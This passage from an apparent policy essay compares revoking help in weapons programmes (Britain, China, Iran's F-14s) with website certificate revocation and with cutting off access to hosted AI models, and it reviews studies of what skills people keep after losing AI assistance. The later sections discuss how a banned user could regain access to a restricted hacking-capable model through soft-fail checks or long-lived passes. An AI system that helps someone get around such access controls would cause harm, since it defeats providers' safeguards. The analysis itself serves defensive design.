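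In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb by copying the one dropped on Nagasaki. That bomb worked by implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it undergoes a runaway chain reaction. The British had left their written records at Los Alamos, as agreed, but MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how the returning scientists helped compile a working manual from memory. The physicist Klaus Fuchs was especially useful because, having spied on Los Alamos for the Soviet Union, he remembered the work there very well and had taken some papers with him.

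The team could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but often didn't know how to make the parts. Nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't dissolve. They had to work out the chemistry of polonium, which they needed for the initiator, a device that starts the chain reaction with a burst of neutrons. They also had to repeat experiments whose results were still in American files. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team never found a way to prevent this, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

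The final British bomb was not a copy of the American one. The Americans had assembled theirs on the ground, but the British thought it too dangerous for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon. They wanted to finish assembly in flight, then worried that doing so might accidentally start a chain reaction, so they changed the central part of the design in 1950 and again in 1951.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, after the United States had stopped sharing nuclear technology. In 1944, planners had expected a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The bomb took five years, longer than the first American one. The loss of American help explains only part of the difference. Britain also had less money for making plutonium, and other government bodies were slow to release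 skilled staff.

Leonard Owen, an engineer on the programme, later spoke of the McMahon Act as a good thing, according to UK Defence Journal. He had reason to be proud of what Britain built without American help, and that work improved Britain's bargaining position. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb.

### What the Soviet advisers left behind in China

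Between 1954 and 1958, China signed six agreements with the Soviet Union on nuclear science and industry. Shen and Xia (2012) argue in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave this help mostly in return for Mao Zedong's political support. China got a research reactor, a cyclotron (a machine for nuclear experiments), help with finding uranium, and training for its engineers. In October 1957 the Soviets also promised equipment for enriching uranium and a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints.

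The Soviet Union never delivered the model atomic bomb that Khrushchev had promised China. He began to regret the promise after China shelled an island held by Taiwan in the summer of 1958 without consulting Moscow. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for the model, then complained that the room wasn't secure enough. By one account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send it. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it was suspending delivery, and China later named its bomb project 596 after that year and month. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

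The Soviets had held back a good deal even in the friendlier years. Their weapons specialists could lecture only on the parts of a 1951 bomb they had been responsible for. MacKenzie reports that Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Two of the specialists left behind shredded papers on implosion, which the Chinese read and used.

The Soviet Union had promised China help with 30 nuclear industrial projects, but by September 1960 only nine were complete. Another nine had to shut down because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials. Elsewhere, Chinese engineers often had to start over because they hadn't yet mastered the key technology. The Soviets had never shared their best work on the diffusion barrier, a fine filter needed to enrich uranium. The bomb's designers also struggled with casting explosives, choosing materials for the initiator, and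 bubbles in the uranium.

China's missile programme suffered much less, as the Soviet withdrawal did little harm to work the Chinese had already learned to do themselves. In December 1957 the Soviets delivered complete R-2 rockets, a model they had already retired, and then sent 103 specialists to teach Chinese soldiers how to use them. After three months of one-to-one training, the Chinese took over the teaching. In November 1960, less than three months after the last nuclear adviser left, China launched its first short-range ballistic missile.

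China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal slowed China down, perhaps considerably, but came far too late to stop it, and that the test could not have succeeded that year without the earlier aid. They don't estimate the delay in years, but a Soviet letter from June 1959 suggests an upper limit. In it, Moscow argued that China needed at least two more years to make the material for a bomb, so the model could wait. If that was right, China could not have tested before mid-1961 even with full Soviet help, and the cut-off delayed the test by a little over three years at most. But Moscow wanted to play down the harm, so this limit is only rough.

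Historians also disagree about how much the aid helped. Soviet leaders said it saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that claim and calls the aid a hindrance in the longer term. The Soviet figure looks inflated, since Britain and France each needed only about five years. But it's hard to see how a reactor, a cyclotron and hundreds of trained engineers could have held China back.

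Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to send the model a "blunder". He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese and left Moscow without any leverage. A supplier can influence a partner by threatening to end its help, but it loses most of that influence once it carries out the threat.

### Iran's F-14s

In the 1970s Iran ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, then the US Navy's most advanced fighter. It had received 79, along with long-range Phoenix missiles, by the time of the 1979 revolution. Americans had trained the pilots and mechanics, and American contractors did much of the difficult maintenance. After the revolution the contractors left and the United States stopped sending parts. Iran also lost some of the skill it had paid for when the new government purged the air force.

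When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran let some of its pilots out of prison, and the F-14s fought throughout the eight-year war. The crews could still fly them and do routine repairs. Parts were a much bigger problem, and mechanics stripped some jets to keep others in the air. Outside estimates of how many could fly at one time ranged from fewer than ten to several dozen. Iran couldn't replace the Phoenix missiles it fired, and the rest were getting old, so its engineers tried to adapt an American ground-launched missile, the Hawk, to the jet.

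Iran later learned to make some of the parts itself and to overhaul the jets, and it got other parts from smugglers. After the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon stopped selling surplus parts and had retired jets shredded so their parts couldn't reach Iran. Even so, Iran still had a few F-14s flying in the 2020s and had built its own missile modelled on the Phoenix. By then the design was half a century old, and other air forces had far better aircraft.

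Knowing how to fly or service an F-14 doesn't help much with making a turbine blade for one. The aircraft needs thousands of different parts, many of which wear out, so the United States could still affect Iran's fleet by withholding parts decades after the last delivery. A nuclear bomb programme also needs special equipment, but once Britain and China could make their own material and components, their former partners had little left to withhold.

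### Can a country forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a nuclear bomb depends on tacit knowledge as well as written instructions. If all design work stopped and the old designers died without training successors, that knowledge would be lost. The drawings would survive, but a government that wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the craft, so nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in that qualified sense.

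By early 1943 physicists already understood the basic idea of the atomic bomb, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory allowed for 18 physicists with 20 assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, mostly because the engineering turned out to be so hard.

The two sociologists then interviewed American weapons designers, who said that even their best computer models left out important physics and that they relied on judgement to fill the gaps. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One experienced designer had tried to write a secret textbook of everything a designer should know, but had given up. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

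Finally, they looked at how the bomb spread. If written instructions were enough to build one, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. The dates below come from MacKenzie's book.

| Country | Help with design from an earlier programme | Start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description from Fuchs, but no experienced people | 1945–1949 |
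| Britain | Former Los Alamos scientists and a manual | 1947–1952 |
| France | None known | 1955–1960 |
| China | A little from Soviet advisers | About 1955–1964 |

No later programme was faster than the American one, which fits the theory. But Britain and France both took five years, and Britain should have been faster if personal experience mattered so much. MacKenzie admits that these times aren't conclusive, because they also depend on how urgently a country worked and how long it took to make plutonium or enriched uranium.

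The designers also had a motive to exaggerate the importance of their own judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the need to keep their skills alive was an argument against one. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious problem is that most of the interviewees had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons with little room for error. A government that only wanted a crude bomb might need far less skill.

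The best-known evidence against the theory is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began in 1964. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design an atomic bomb from public information. Experts judged that their design would work. But the physicists never had to build it, and when they described an experiment they wanted to run, laboratory staff supplied the likely result. They therefore skipped much of the work that the British and Chinese had struggled with.

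Later programmes can also learn from nuclear power and conventional explosives, buy machines that the first designers had to invent, and start out knowing that a bomb is possible. Iraq tried to build a bomb this way from about the mid-1970s. It bought furnaces for casting uranium, high-speed cameras for studying explosions and computer programs relevant to weapons, but still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Its designs were so prone to going off by accident that one inspector thought a fall from a desk might set a bomb off.

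Iraq's main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, according to MacKenzie. But Israel had also bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to concentrate on enriching uranium, a harder job. Iraq's case is good evidence that buying equipment isn't enough to build a bomb, but we can't tell from it how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

Losing tacit knowledge would probably make a country slower to build a bomb again, but would not stop one that was determined and had the material. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of such knowledge as one part of disarmament, alongside changes to materials, institutions and governance. That seems safer than relying on the loss of knowledge alone.

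### How fast do organisations forget?

Economists have tried to measure this kind of loss in factories. They treat experience as a stock that grows with each unit a factory makes and shrinks over time. If a factory keeps 90 percent of its experience from one month to the next, it has to replace the other 10 percent through new production to stay level.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They found that a yard kept only about 75 percent of its experience each month. At that rate almost nothing would remain after a year without work:

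$$0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$$

That result is doubtful. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller, and Thompson concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

The evidence from aircraft is stronger. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours as the first. Then output fell and the hours per plane rose. They were still high in 1980, when production had picked up again. An ordinary learning curve can't explain this, because it assumes a company never loses experience.

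Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96 percent of its experience each month. For a year without building any planes, that gives:

$$0.96^{12} \approx 0.61$$

So 61 percent of the experience would remain, and productivity would fall by less than experience did. In Benkard's model, doubling experience cuts the hours needed to build a plane by 35 to 40 percent. The same workers could still build the next plane, but losing 39 percent of the experience would add about 36 to 43 percent to the hours it takes.

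Lockheed never stopped production for a year in Benkard's data, so this calculation extrapolates beyond the data. Some of the loss also had little to do with memory. When Lockheed laid people off, union rules let senior workers take the jobs of junior ones, and when it hired again, many people moved back up. A single opening could lead to as many as ten job changes, each of which might require retraining. A company that kept the same team together would probably lose less.

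That may help explain why Britain and China did so well. After their partners stopped teaching them, their scientists kept working on the same problem every day, so they kept gaining experience. Forgetting is a bigger threat if the cut-off also ends the practice, as it might for a person whose only experience of a task was asking an AI model to do it.

### The programmes that stalled

Britain and China are famous cases because their programmes succeeded, which partly explains why revocation looks weak. A fair test would start with every programme that lost a foreign partner, including those that quietly closed. Those failures are harder to find because governments have little reason to publicise them and historians have less to write about.

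Egypt hired German engineers to build missiles in the early 1960s and displayed the first ones at a parade in 1962, but the missiles still lacked a reliable guidance system. Israeli agents threatened the engineers and sent letter bombs, while West Germany tempted some of them home with jobs. Most had left by the later 1960s, and the programme never produced a dependable missile. Their departure wasn't the only reason for Egypt to give up, because it was also fighting an expensive war in Yemen and could get missiles from the Soviet Union.

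Timing seems to matter a great deal, because a cut-off does most harm when the user still needs parts, updates or coaching. The German engineers left before anyone had solved the guidance problem, whereas the Soviet specialists stayed in China long enough to teach soldiers to use the R-2. China's nuclear programme succeeded as a whole, but nine of its projects closed for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

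The countries that succeeded also made an effort that few others could match. Building China's bomb took several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants trained to look for and refine uranium. A government or a large company, such as a Chinese AI developer that loses its accounts with an American rival, may be able to make a similar effort. A small group that loses access at the same stage may have to give up.

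## Why does revoking digital certificates often fail?

Britain and China could keep using what their partners had taught them without anyone's consent. A website's stolen private key, by contrast, is useful to the thief only while other people's browsers accept it. For years, most browsers had no dependable way to find out which keys to refuse, so stolen keys were hard to revoke despite this dependence.

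### What a certificate does

A website certificate is a public file that links a web address to a cryptographic key. The certificate contains the public half of the key, and the site's owner keeps the private half secret. An organisation called a certificate authority checks that the owner controls the address and then signs the file. The largest authority is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit.

When a customer visits a bank's website, the bank's server sends the certificate and uses the private key to prove that the certificate is its own. The browser checks that proof, the authority's signature and the expiry date, then sets up an encrypted connection.

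A thief who copies a bank's private key can make a fake server pass the browser's identity check. The thief still has to get customers to connect to that server, perhaps by running the wifi in a café. Their browsers will then show the bank's address without any warning, and the thief can read the passwords the customers type.

The authority can't take back the stolen key or alter existing copies of the certificate. It can only publish a notice that it has revoked the certificate. The thief can still use the key against anyone whose browser misses the notice.

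### How the news reaches browsers

The oldest method is a revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates that an authority has revoked. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) prints one from Let's Encrypt with 1,562 entries. A browser could rely on that list for nine days before fetching the next, and might accept a newly revoked certificate in the meantime. Lists can also take longer to download than most people would wait for a page to open. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the typical certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes and that the largest list was 76 megabytes.

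With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the authority about one certificate and gets a short signed answer. This is quicker than fetching a list, but it still delayed connections in Firefox by a median of 100 milliseconds, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). The request also shows the authority which site the person is visiting.

Stapling avoids both problems. The website's server collects the signed answer in advance and attaches it to the certificate, so the browser doesn't have to contact the authority. But each site has to turn stapling on, and in March 2015 Liu and colleagues found that only about 3 percent of certificates were on servers that consistently supported it. Stapling also does little to stop a thief, who can leave the answer off when running a fake site.

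Browser makers can also send out a list of revoked certificates, much as they send software updates. Google does this for Chrome with files called CRLSets. The browser checks each certificate against the list on the user's own device, so the check doesn't reveal which sites the person visits. But Google limited the file to 250 kilobytes, too small to hold most revocations. Liu and colleagues found only 41,105 of some 11.5 million revocations in it. Even for the thousand most popular web domains, it had included just 41 of 392 revoked certificates.

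### Why browsers carry on without an answer

When a revocation check gets no reply, most browsers accept the certificate and open the page, which engineers call soft-fail. An attacker who controls a café's wifi well enough to send customers to a fake bank site can usually block the check too, so it fails during the attack it was meant to stop. In a passage that APNIC quotes, Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security, called online checking useless for this reason. Chrome stopped making OCSP checks in 2012.

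The alternative is hard-fail, where the browser refuses to open the page until it gets an answer. If an authority's status server broke down, every site that relied on it could become unreachable, which would give attackers a good reason to overload the server. Users would probably blame the browser, especially if the same page opened in a rival one. If only one browser maker adopted hard-fail, it would therefore lose users over a protection that most of them would never notice.

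Liu and colleagues still preferred hard-fail. They pointed out that authorities could spread copies of their answers across many servers, as large websites do with their pages, and that user complaints would push unreliable authorities to improve. That would help with overloaded servers, but less with hotel wifi, which may block everything, including the check, until the guest logs in.

A compromise called Must-Staple let a site's owner request a certificate that browsers should reject unless it came with a recent signed answer from a status server. According to Helme, a security researcher, few owners wanted their site's availability to depend on a server they didn't control. Like the browser makers, most owners accepted a small risk of a serious attack to avoid more frequent breakdowns.

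### What site owners did after Heartbleed

A browser can only find a revocation if the certificate's owner has asked for one. The best evidence on how often owners do so comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software many websites used for encrypted connections. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, possibly including the private key, without leaving a record. Owners therefore had to repair the software, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate.

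In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) treated the Heartbleed flaw as a natural experiment. They used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet from October 2013 to the end of April 2014 and kept the certificates belonging to the million most popular sites. They inferred which servers had probably run the faulty software from the optional features each server offered. This method identified 98 percent of the servers they tested that another team had already confirmed as vulnerable.

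The study found 107,712 certificates whose keys the flaw could have exposed. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced only 27 percent of them and revoked fewer than 13 percent. Far more owners had repaired their software, leaving only about 10 percent of the affected certificates on a vulnerable server.

Many owners seem to have thought a new certificate was enough. They had still not revoked 60 percent of the certificates they replaced because of Heartbleed. A thief could keep using an old certificate and its key even after the bank's real server had switched to a new one. About 4 percent of the replacements reused the old key, which made them pointless.

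People caused most of the delay. Authorities had updated 95 percent of their revocation lists within the previous day, so they could have added new entries quickly. But revocations dropped every weekend. Some of the seven administrators who replied to the researchers thought they were safe because they had repaired the software soon after the flaw was announced, although it had existed for two years. These replies are anecdotal but consistent with the revocation data.

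Another team searched stored network traffic and found no sign that anyone had used Heartbleed before it became public, so attackers may have stolen few of the exposed keys. But an owner could not tell whether a particular key was safe. If the remaining owners never revoked their old certificates, a fifth of those they had replaced would stay valid for at least two more years, and a few until 2020.

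An authority may also hesitate even when it knows which certificates to revoke. In 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that it had issued certificates without properly repeating a required check. It announced that it would revoke more than 3 million, but *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) reports that it revoked only 1.7 million. Let's Encrypt held back because revoking the rest at once would have broken too many working sites. Withdrawing a permission does more harm when more people rely on it.

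### Which browsers checked

Liu and colleagues studied about five million certificates collected in scans between October 2013 and March 2015. Certificate authorities had revoked more than 8 percent of the unexpired ones, mostly because of Heartbleed. Servers were still using roughly 14,000 revoked certificates, over 0.6 percent of all those in use, including one on an Apple server and another on a US government server. The owners had presumably replaced the certificate on most of their machines and missed one.

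If browsers normally open pages from a forgotten server that still uses its owner's revoked certificate, they would probably accept the same certificate from a thief. To test whether browsers reject revoked certificates, the researchers set up their own certificate authority and built 244 test cases, varying which certificates were revoked and whether the status information was available. They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

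None of the browsers handled every case correctly. Internet Explorer did best, and its newest version rejected a site's certificate when it couldn't find out whether the certificate had been revoked. Firefox ignored the revocation lists published by certificate authorities. Chrome mostly checked certificates whose owners had paid for extra identity checks. Mobile browsers didn't check for revocation at all. The standard Android browser requested the certificate's status, stapled to the site's reply, but opened the page even when that status was "revoked".

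Certificate owners could excuse rarely revoking certificates by saying that browsers seldom checked, and browser makers could use the rarity of revocation as an excuse not to check. The browser results are more than ten years old and may not describe current versions, but they help explain why the industry turned to a method that doesn't depend on either group.

### Letting certificates expire

Every certificate has an end date, which the browser compares with the device's clock. The browser can do this without contacting anyone, so an attacker can't prevent the check by blocking access to the certificate authority. The certificate stops working on that date even if the owner never notices that the key was stolen, and a thief who has only the key can't renew it without proving control of the web address.

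Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, along with the cost of running a service that handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt still publishes revocation lists. In January 2026 it also began offering everyone certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) explains that revocation is too unreliable to protect many users before a certificate expires.

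The rest of the industry is moving the same way more slowly. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. No member voted against it, though five authorities abstained. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives as one reason that authorities don't always revoke certificates on time, even when the rules require it, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

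The benefit is easy to estimate if we assume that nobody ever checks for revocation. Let $L$ be the certificate's lifetime and $u$ the time the owner uses it before replacing it, and suppose a theft is equally likely at any moment of that use. The average theft then happens after $u/2$, which leaves the thief with

$$\text{average time usable} = L - \frac{u}{2}$$

If the owner uses the certificate until it expires, this is half the lifetime. Most careful owners replace it earlier to avoid an accidental lapse, and the old certificate stays valid after they stop using it. The last column below assumes they replace it after two-thirds of its life. The dates for the maximum lifetimes come from DigiCert, a certificate authority.

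| Lifetime | Where it applies | Average time usable, if kept to the end | Average time usable, if replaced after two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Maximum before 15 March 2026 | 199 days | 265 days |
| 200 days | Maximum from 15 March 2026 | 100 days | 133 days |
| 100 days | Maximum from 15 March 2027 | 50 days | 67 days |
| 90 days | Let's Encrypt's standard certificate, due to fall to 45 days | 45 days | 60 days |
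| 47 days | Maximum from 15 March 2029 | 23.5 days | 31 days |
| 160 hours | Let's Encrypt's optional short-lived certificate | 3.3 days | 4.4 days |

Cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 reduces the average time a stolen key remains usable by 88 percent, but a month is still plenty of time to collect passwords. Six-day certificates shorten that time much further. A thief who can choose when to steal the key would do so just after a renewal and get nearly the full lifetime.

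The calculation also depends on the owner creating a new key at each renewal. Zhang and colleagues found that, at times, up to 53 percent of replacement certificates used the same key as before. Certificates are public, so a thief who has that key can copy the new certificate from the real site and continue using the stolen key. Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who still has access to the server and can copy each new key.

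Short lifetimes have a drawback too, because a site goes down if its owner doesn't renew in time. Renewing a certificate by hand every six days is impractical, so Let's Encrypt is keeping short-lived certificates optional for now. Short lifetimes also bring back some of the dependence on authorities that led browser makers to reject hard-fail. But an owner who renews a few days early has time to deal with a breakdown, while a browser can wait only a fraction of a second for a status check.

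### A complete list on every device

Pushed lists have also improved. Firefox's new system, CRLite, covers every revoked certificate in the public certificate logs, around four million in 2025. Desktop Firefox has used it since version 137, and Mozilla updates it every 12 hours. Users download about 300 kilobytes a day on average, half the size of Chrome's recent lists, which covered about 1 percent of revocations.

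CRLite fits so much into a small file by using filters, which are compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. The first filter catches every revoked certificate but also flags some good ones by mistake. Mozilla can see which certificates exist from the public logs, so it finds those mistakes in advance and adds a second filter to correct them. Firefox can then check certificates correctly without storing the whole list.

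This answers much of the criticism of revocation. Firefox sends no revocation query during a visit, so it doesn't reveal which site the person is visiting and an attacker has no query to block, although someone who blocked the updates for long enough could leave the list out of date. But Linux programs outside browsers generally don't check for revocation at all, as Ochtman explains in *Upki*. A project to give them Mozilla's data reached an experimental preview in July 2026, according to *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026).

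A complete revocation list still contains only what owners and authorities report. Three weeks after Heartbleed, even a perfect version of CRLite would have missed more than 87 percent of the exposed certificates. Mozilla also supports shorter certificate lifetimes, partly because a revoked certificate can drop off the list once it expires.

### Where AI access has the same weakness

A company that hosts an AI model is much better placed to revoke access than a certificate authority. It checks permission itself at every request, so it doesn't have to rely on millions of browsers to refuse anyone, and a user who blocks the check gets no answer. That is why Anthropic could shut off Fable for everyone within hours.

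A provider loses this advantage when something other than its own server controls access. To save time, a company may give users a signed digital pass that its partners' servers accept until it expires. If the company closes an account at noon and the pass lasts until midnight, the former user may have access for another 12 hours. Similarly, a reseller that copies the list of approved customers once a day may keep serving a removed customer until the next copy. An on-site model may never contact the provider, so stopping it remotely would require something built into the copy, such as an expiring licence.

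Designers of these systems also have to decide what a server should do when it can't reach the provider's list. Engineers who want to avoid interruptions will be tempted to let users in, as browser makers were. That may be fine for an ordinary chatbot. For a model with restricted hacking abilities, refusing access is safer, because an outage would delay legitimate researchers, but soft-fail would let a banned user back in by blocking the check.

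A provider that checks every request can refuse a stolen password or access key, but only after someone notices the theft, and Heartbleed showed how easily a theft can leave no trace. If keys expire after a few days and each renewal creates a new one, a stolen key stops working even if nobody notices. The same principle supports time-limited access for people in vetted programmes. Each renewal has to involve a real check, such as confirming that the person still works for the approved organisation, because automatic renewal would let a banned user's accomplice keep access.

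Expiry could also help with the proposed certificates for high-risk AI systems. An insurer might never look at the public log of suspensions, but it could easily see that a certificate had expired last month.

Expiry works well against the theft of a website's key because the key is useless once browsers reject it. But any passwords the thief collected before then still open customers' accounts until the customers change them. Attack code saved from an AI model is more like those passwords, because it can still be used after access to the model is revoked.

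## What do users keep after a hosted AI model is switched off?

When a provider switches a model off, users can keep the skills they gained from it and the files they saved, including attack code. Researchers have studied the skills by lending people a model, taking it away and testing what they could do without it. Saved files don't depend on memory, and how long they stay useful depends mostly on their subject.

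### Testing people without the model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand high school maths students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT; another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input to give hints instead of answers; and a control group had only textbooks and other traditional resources. The practice sessions covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

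During practice, students with GPT Base earned grades 48 percent higher than those of a control group that used a textbook, and students with GPT Tutor earned grades 127 percent higher. When the researchers took the models away, the GPT Base students did 17 percent worse than the control group. The GPT Tutor students largely avoided this harm, but they did only roughly as well as the control group, so they kept almost none of their gain from practice.

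Adults showed a similar pattern after about 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online 12 fraction problems with access to GPT-5, then removed it without warning for three more. These people solved 57 percent of the last three, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout.

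That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with GPT-5 could pass that check without knowing how to do fractions. In a second experiment they screened everyone beforehand, and the gap was much smaller, at 71 percent against 77 percent, but still statistically significant.

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether consultants at Boston Consulting Group could do data science outside their normal work. In spring 2024, 487 of the participants each finished two 90-minute tasks. Some had GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it, while the rest learned to use Google and programmers' help sites. The GPT-4 group scored 49 percentage points higher on a coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 on a prediction task. On the coding task, they came close to the firm's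 data scientists.

Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it earlier did no better than the others. The researchers compare the model to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes its wearer stronger only while they wear it. The comparison fits the result, but five questions are weak evidence. One was about the probability of getting three heads in a row, and none involved repeating a task. A consultant who had saved a working script from the coding task could have run it again the next day even if they couldn't answer any of the questions.

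*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is a closer test of learning on the job. The study gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. According to Anthropic, the programmers who had the assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz taken without it, while those who had worked alone averaged 67 percent.

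The biggest gap was in debugging, or working out why code fails. The programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how to debug. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. Fifty-two people is a small sample, but Anthropic has little commercial reason to publish a result that makes coding assistants look bad.

These experiments don't show that AI left people less able than before they used it. In all four, the comparison group worked on the same tasks in the same session without AI and presumably learned from them. A programmer who scored 50 percent on a quiz about an unfamiliar package may still have learned a good deal. A comparison with people who had never attempted the task would better show what a dangerous user gained, but none of the four studies included such a group.

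### Specialists who already had the skill

An expert who relies on AI could end up less skilled than they were before. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

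The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers studied 1,443 examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Something else may still have changed at the centres, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. *Long-term learning and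 not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, takes that study as a reassuring sign.

The Polish centres also never removed the system permanently. Doctors who expected it back the next day may have been less attentive without it but still as able to spot adenomas as before. If so, their detection rate might recover after a few weeks of working alone. The study gives reason for caution about relying on AI, but it didn't measure how skilled doctors would be a month after a permanent cut-off.

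### When part of the gain lasts

The clearest evidence of a lasting gain comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In this experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic, some with AI and others without. They all then took a test without AI, and came back about a week later for another test and essay, again without AI.

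Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the other group, which averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, a little over half the original gain. Graders also rated their second essays higher. Only about 70 percent of the students allowed to use AI had used it, so the average gain among users may have been larger.

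These students may have done better than the programmers partly because of what the researchers asked of them. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could, which encourages them to let the assistant do the work. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main job was to learn, and tied their pay to their performance. Most of the AI users asked ChatGPT to explain things. A few had it write the essay for them. Graders liked those essays, but a week later those students had lost their advantage.

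Other experiments also recorded how people used the model, and their unassisted scores follow much the same pattern.

| Study, and average score of people who had no AI | How people used the model | Number of people | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, 67% | Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| | Relied on it more and more | 4 | 35% |
| | Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
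| | Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| | Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| | Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment, 77% | Asked for answers | 189 | 65% |
| | Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| | Said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% |

People who handed the work to the model tended to learn little, while those who asked for explanations did about as well as people who had worked alone. The likely reason is that people learn how to do a difficult step by working through it. Asking for an explanation keeps them involved in that work, while delegating lets them skip it.

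But people chose these styles themselves, so the table can't prove that the style caused the result. In the last row, the 37 people who said they ignored GPT-5 scored 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for people who never had it. Both groups practised alone, so practice can't explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated, although a short test beforehand hadn't shown this. People who ask for explanations may differ in the same way.

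Other results are mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) found that less educated adults kept a modest part of their improvement when they lost the assistant. But the follow-up came immediately and covered the task they had just done, so it is weak evidence of lasting skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui in which students who had used AI scored 11 points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. That is the longest delay in any of these experiments, but a dangerous user might spend far longer preparing after a cut-off.

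### A user who sets out to learn

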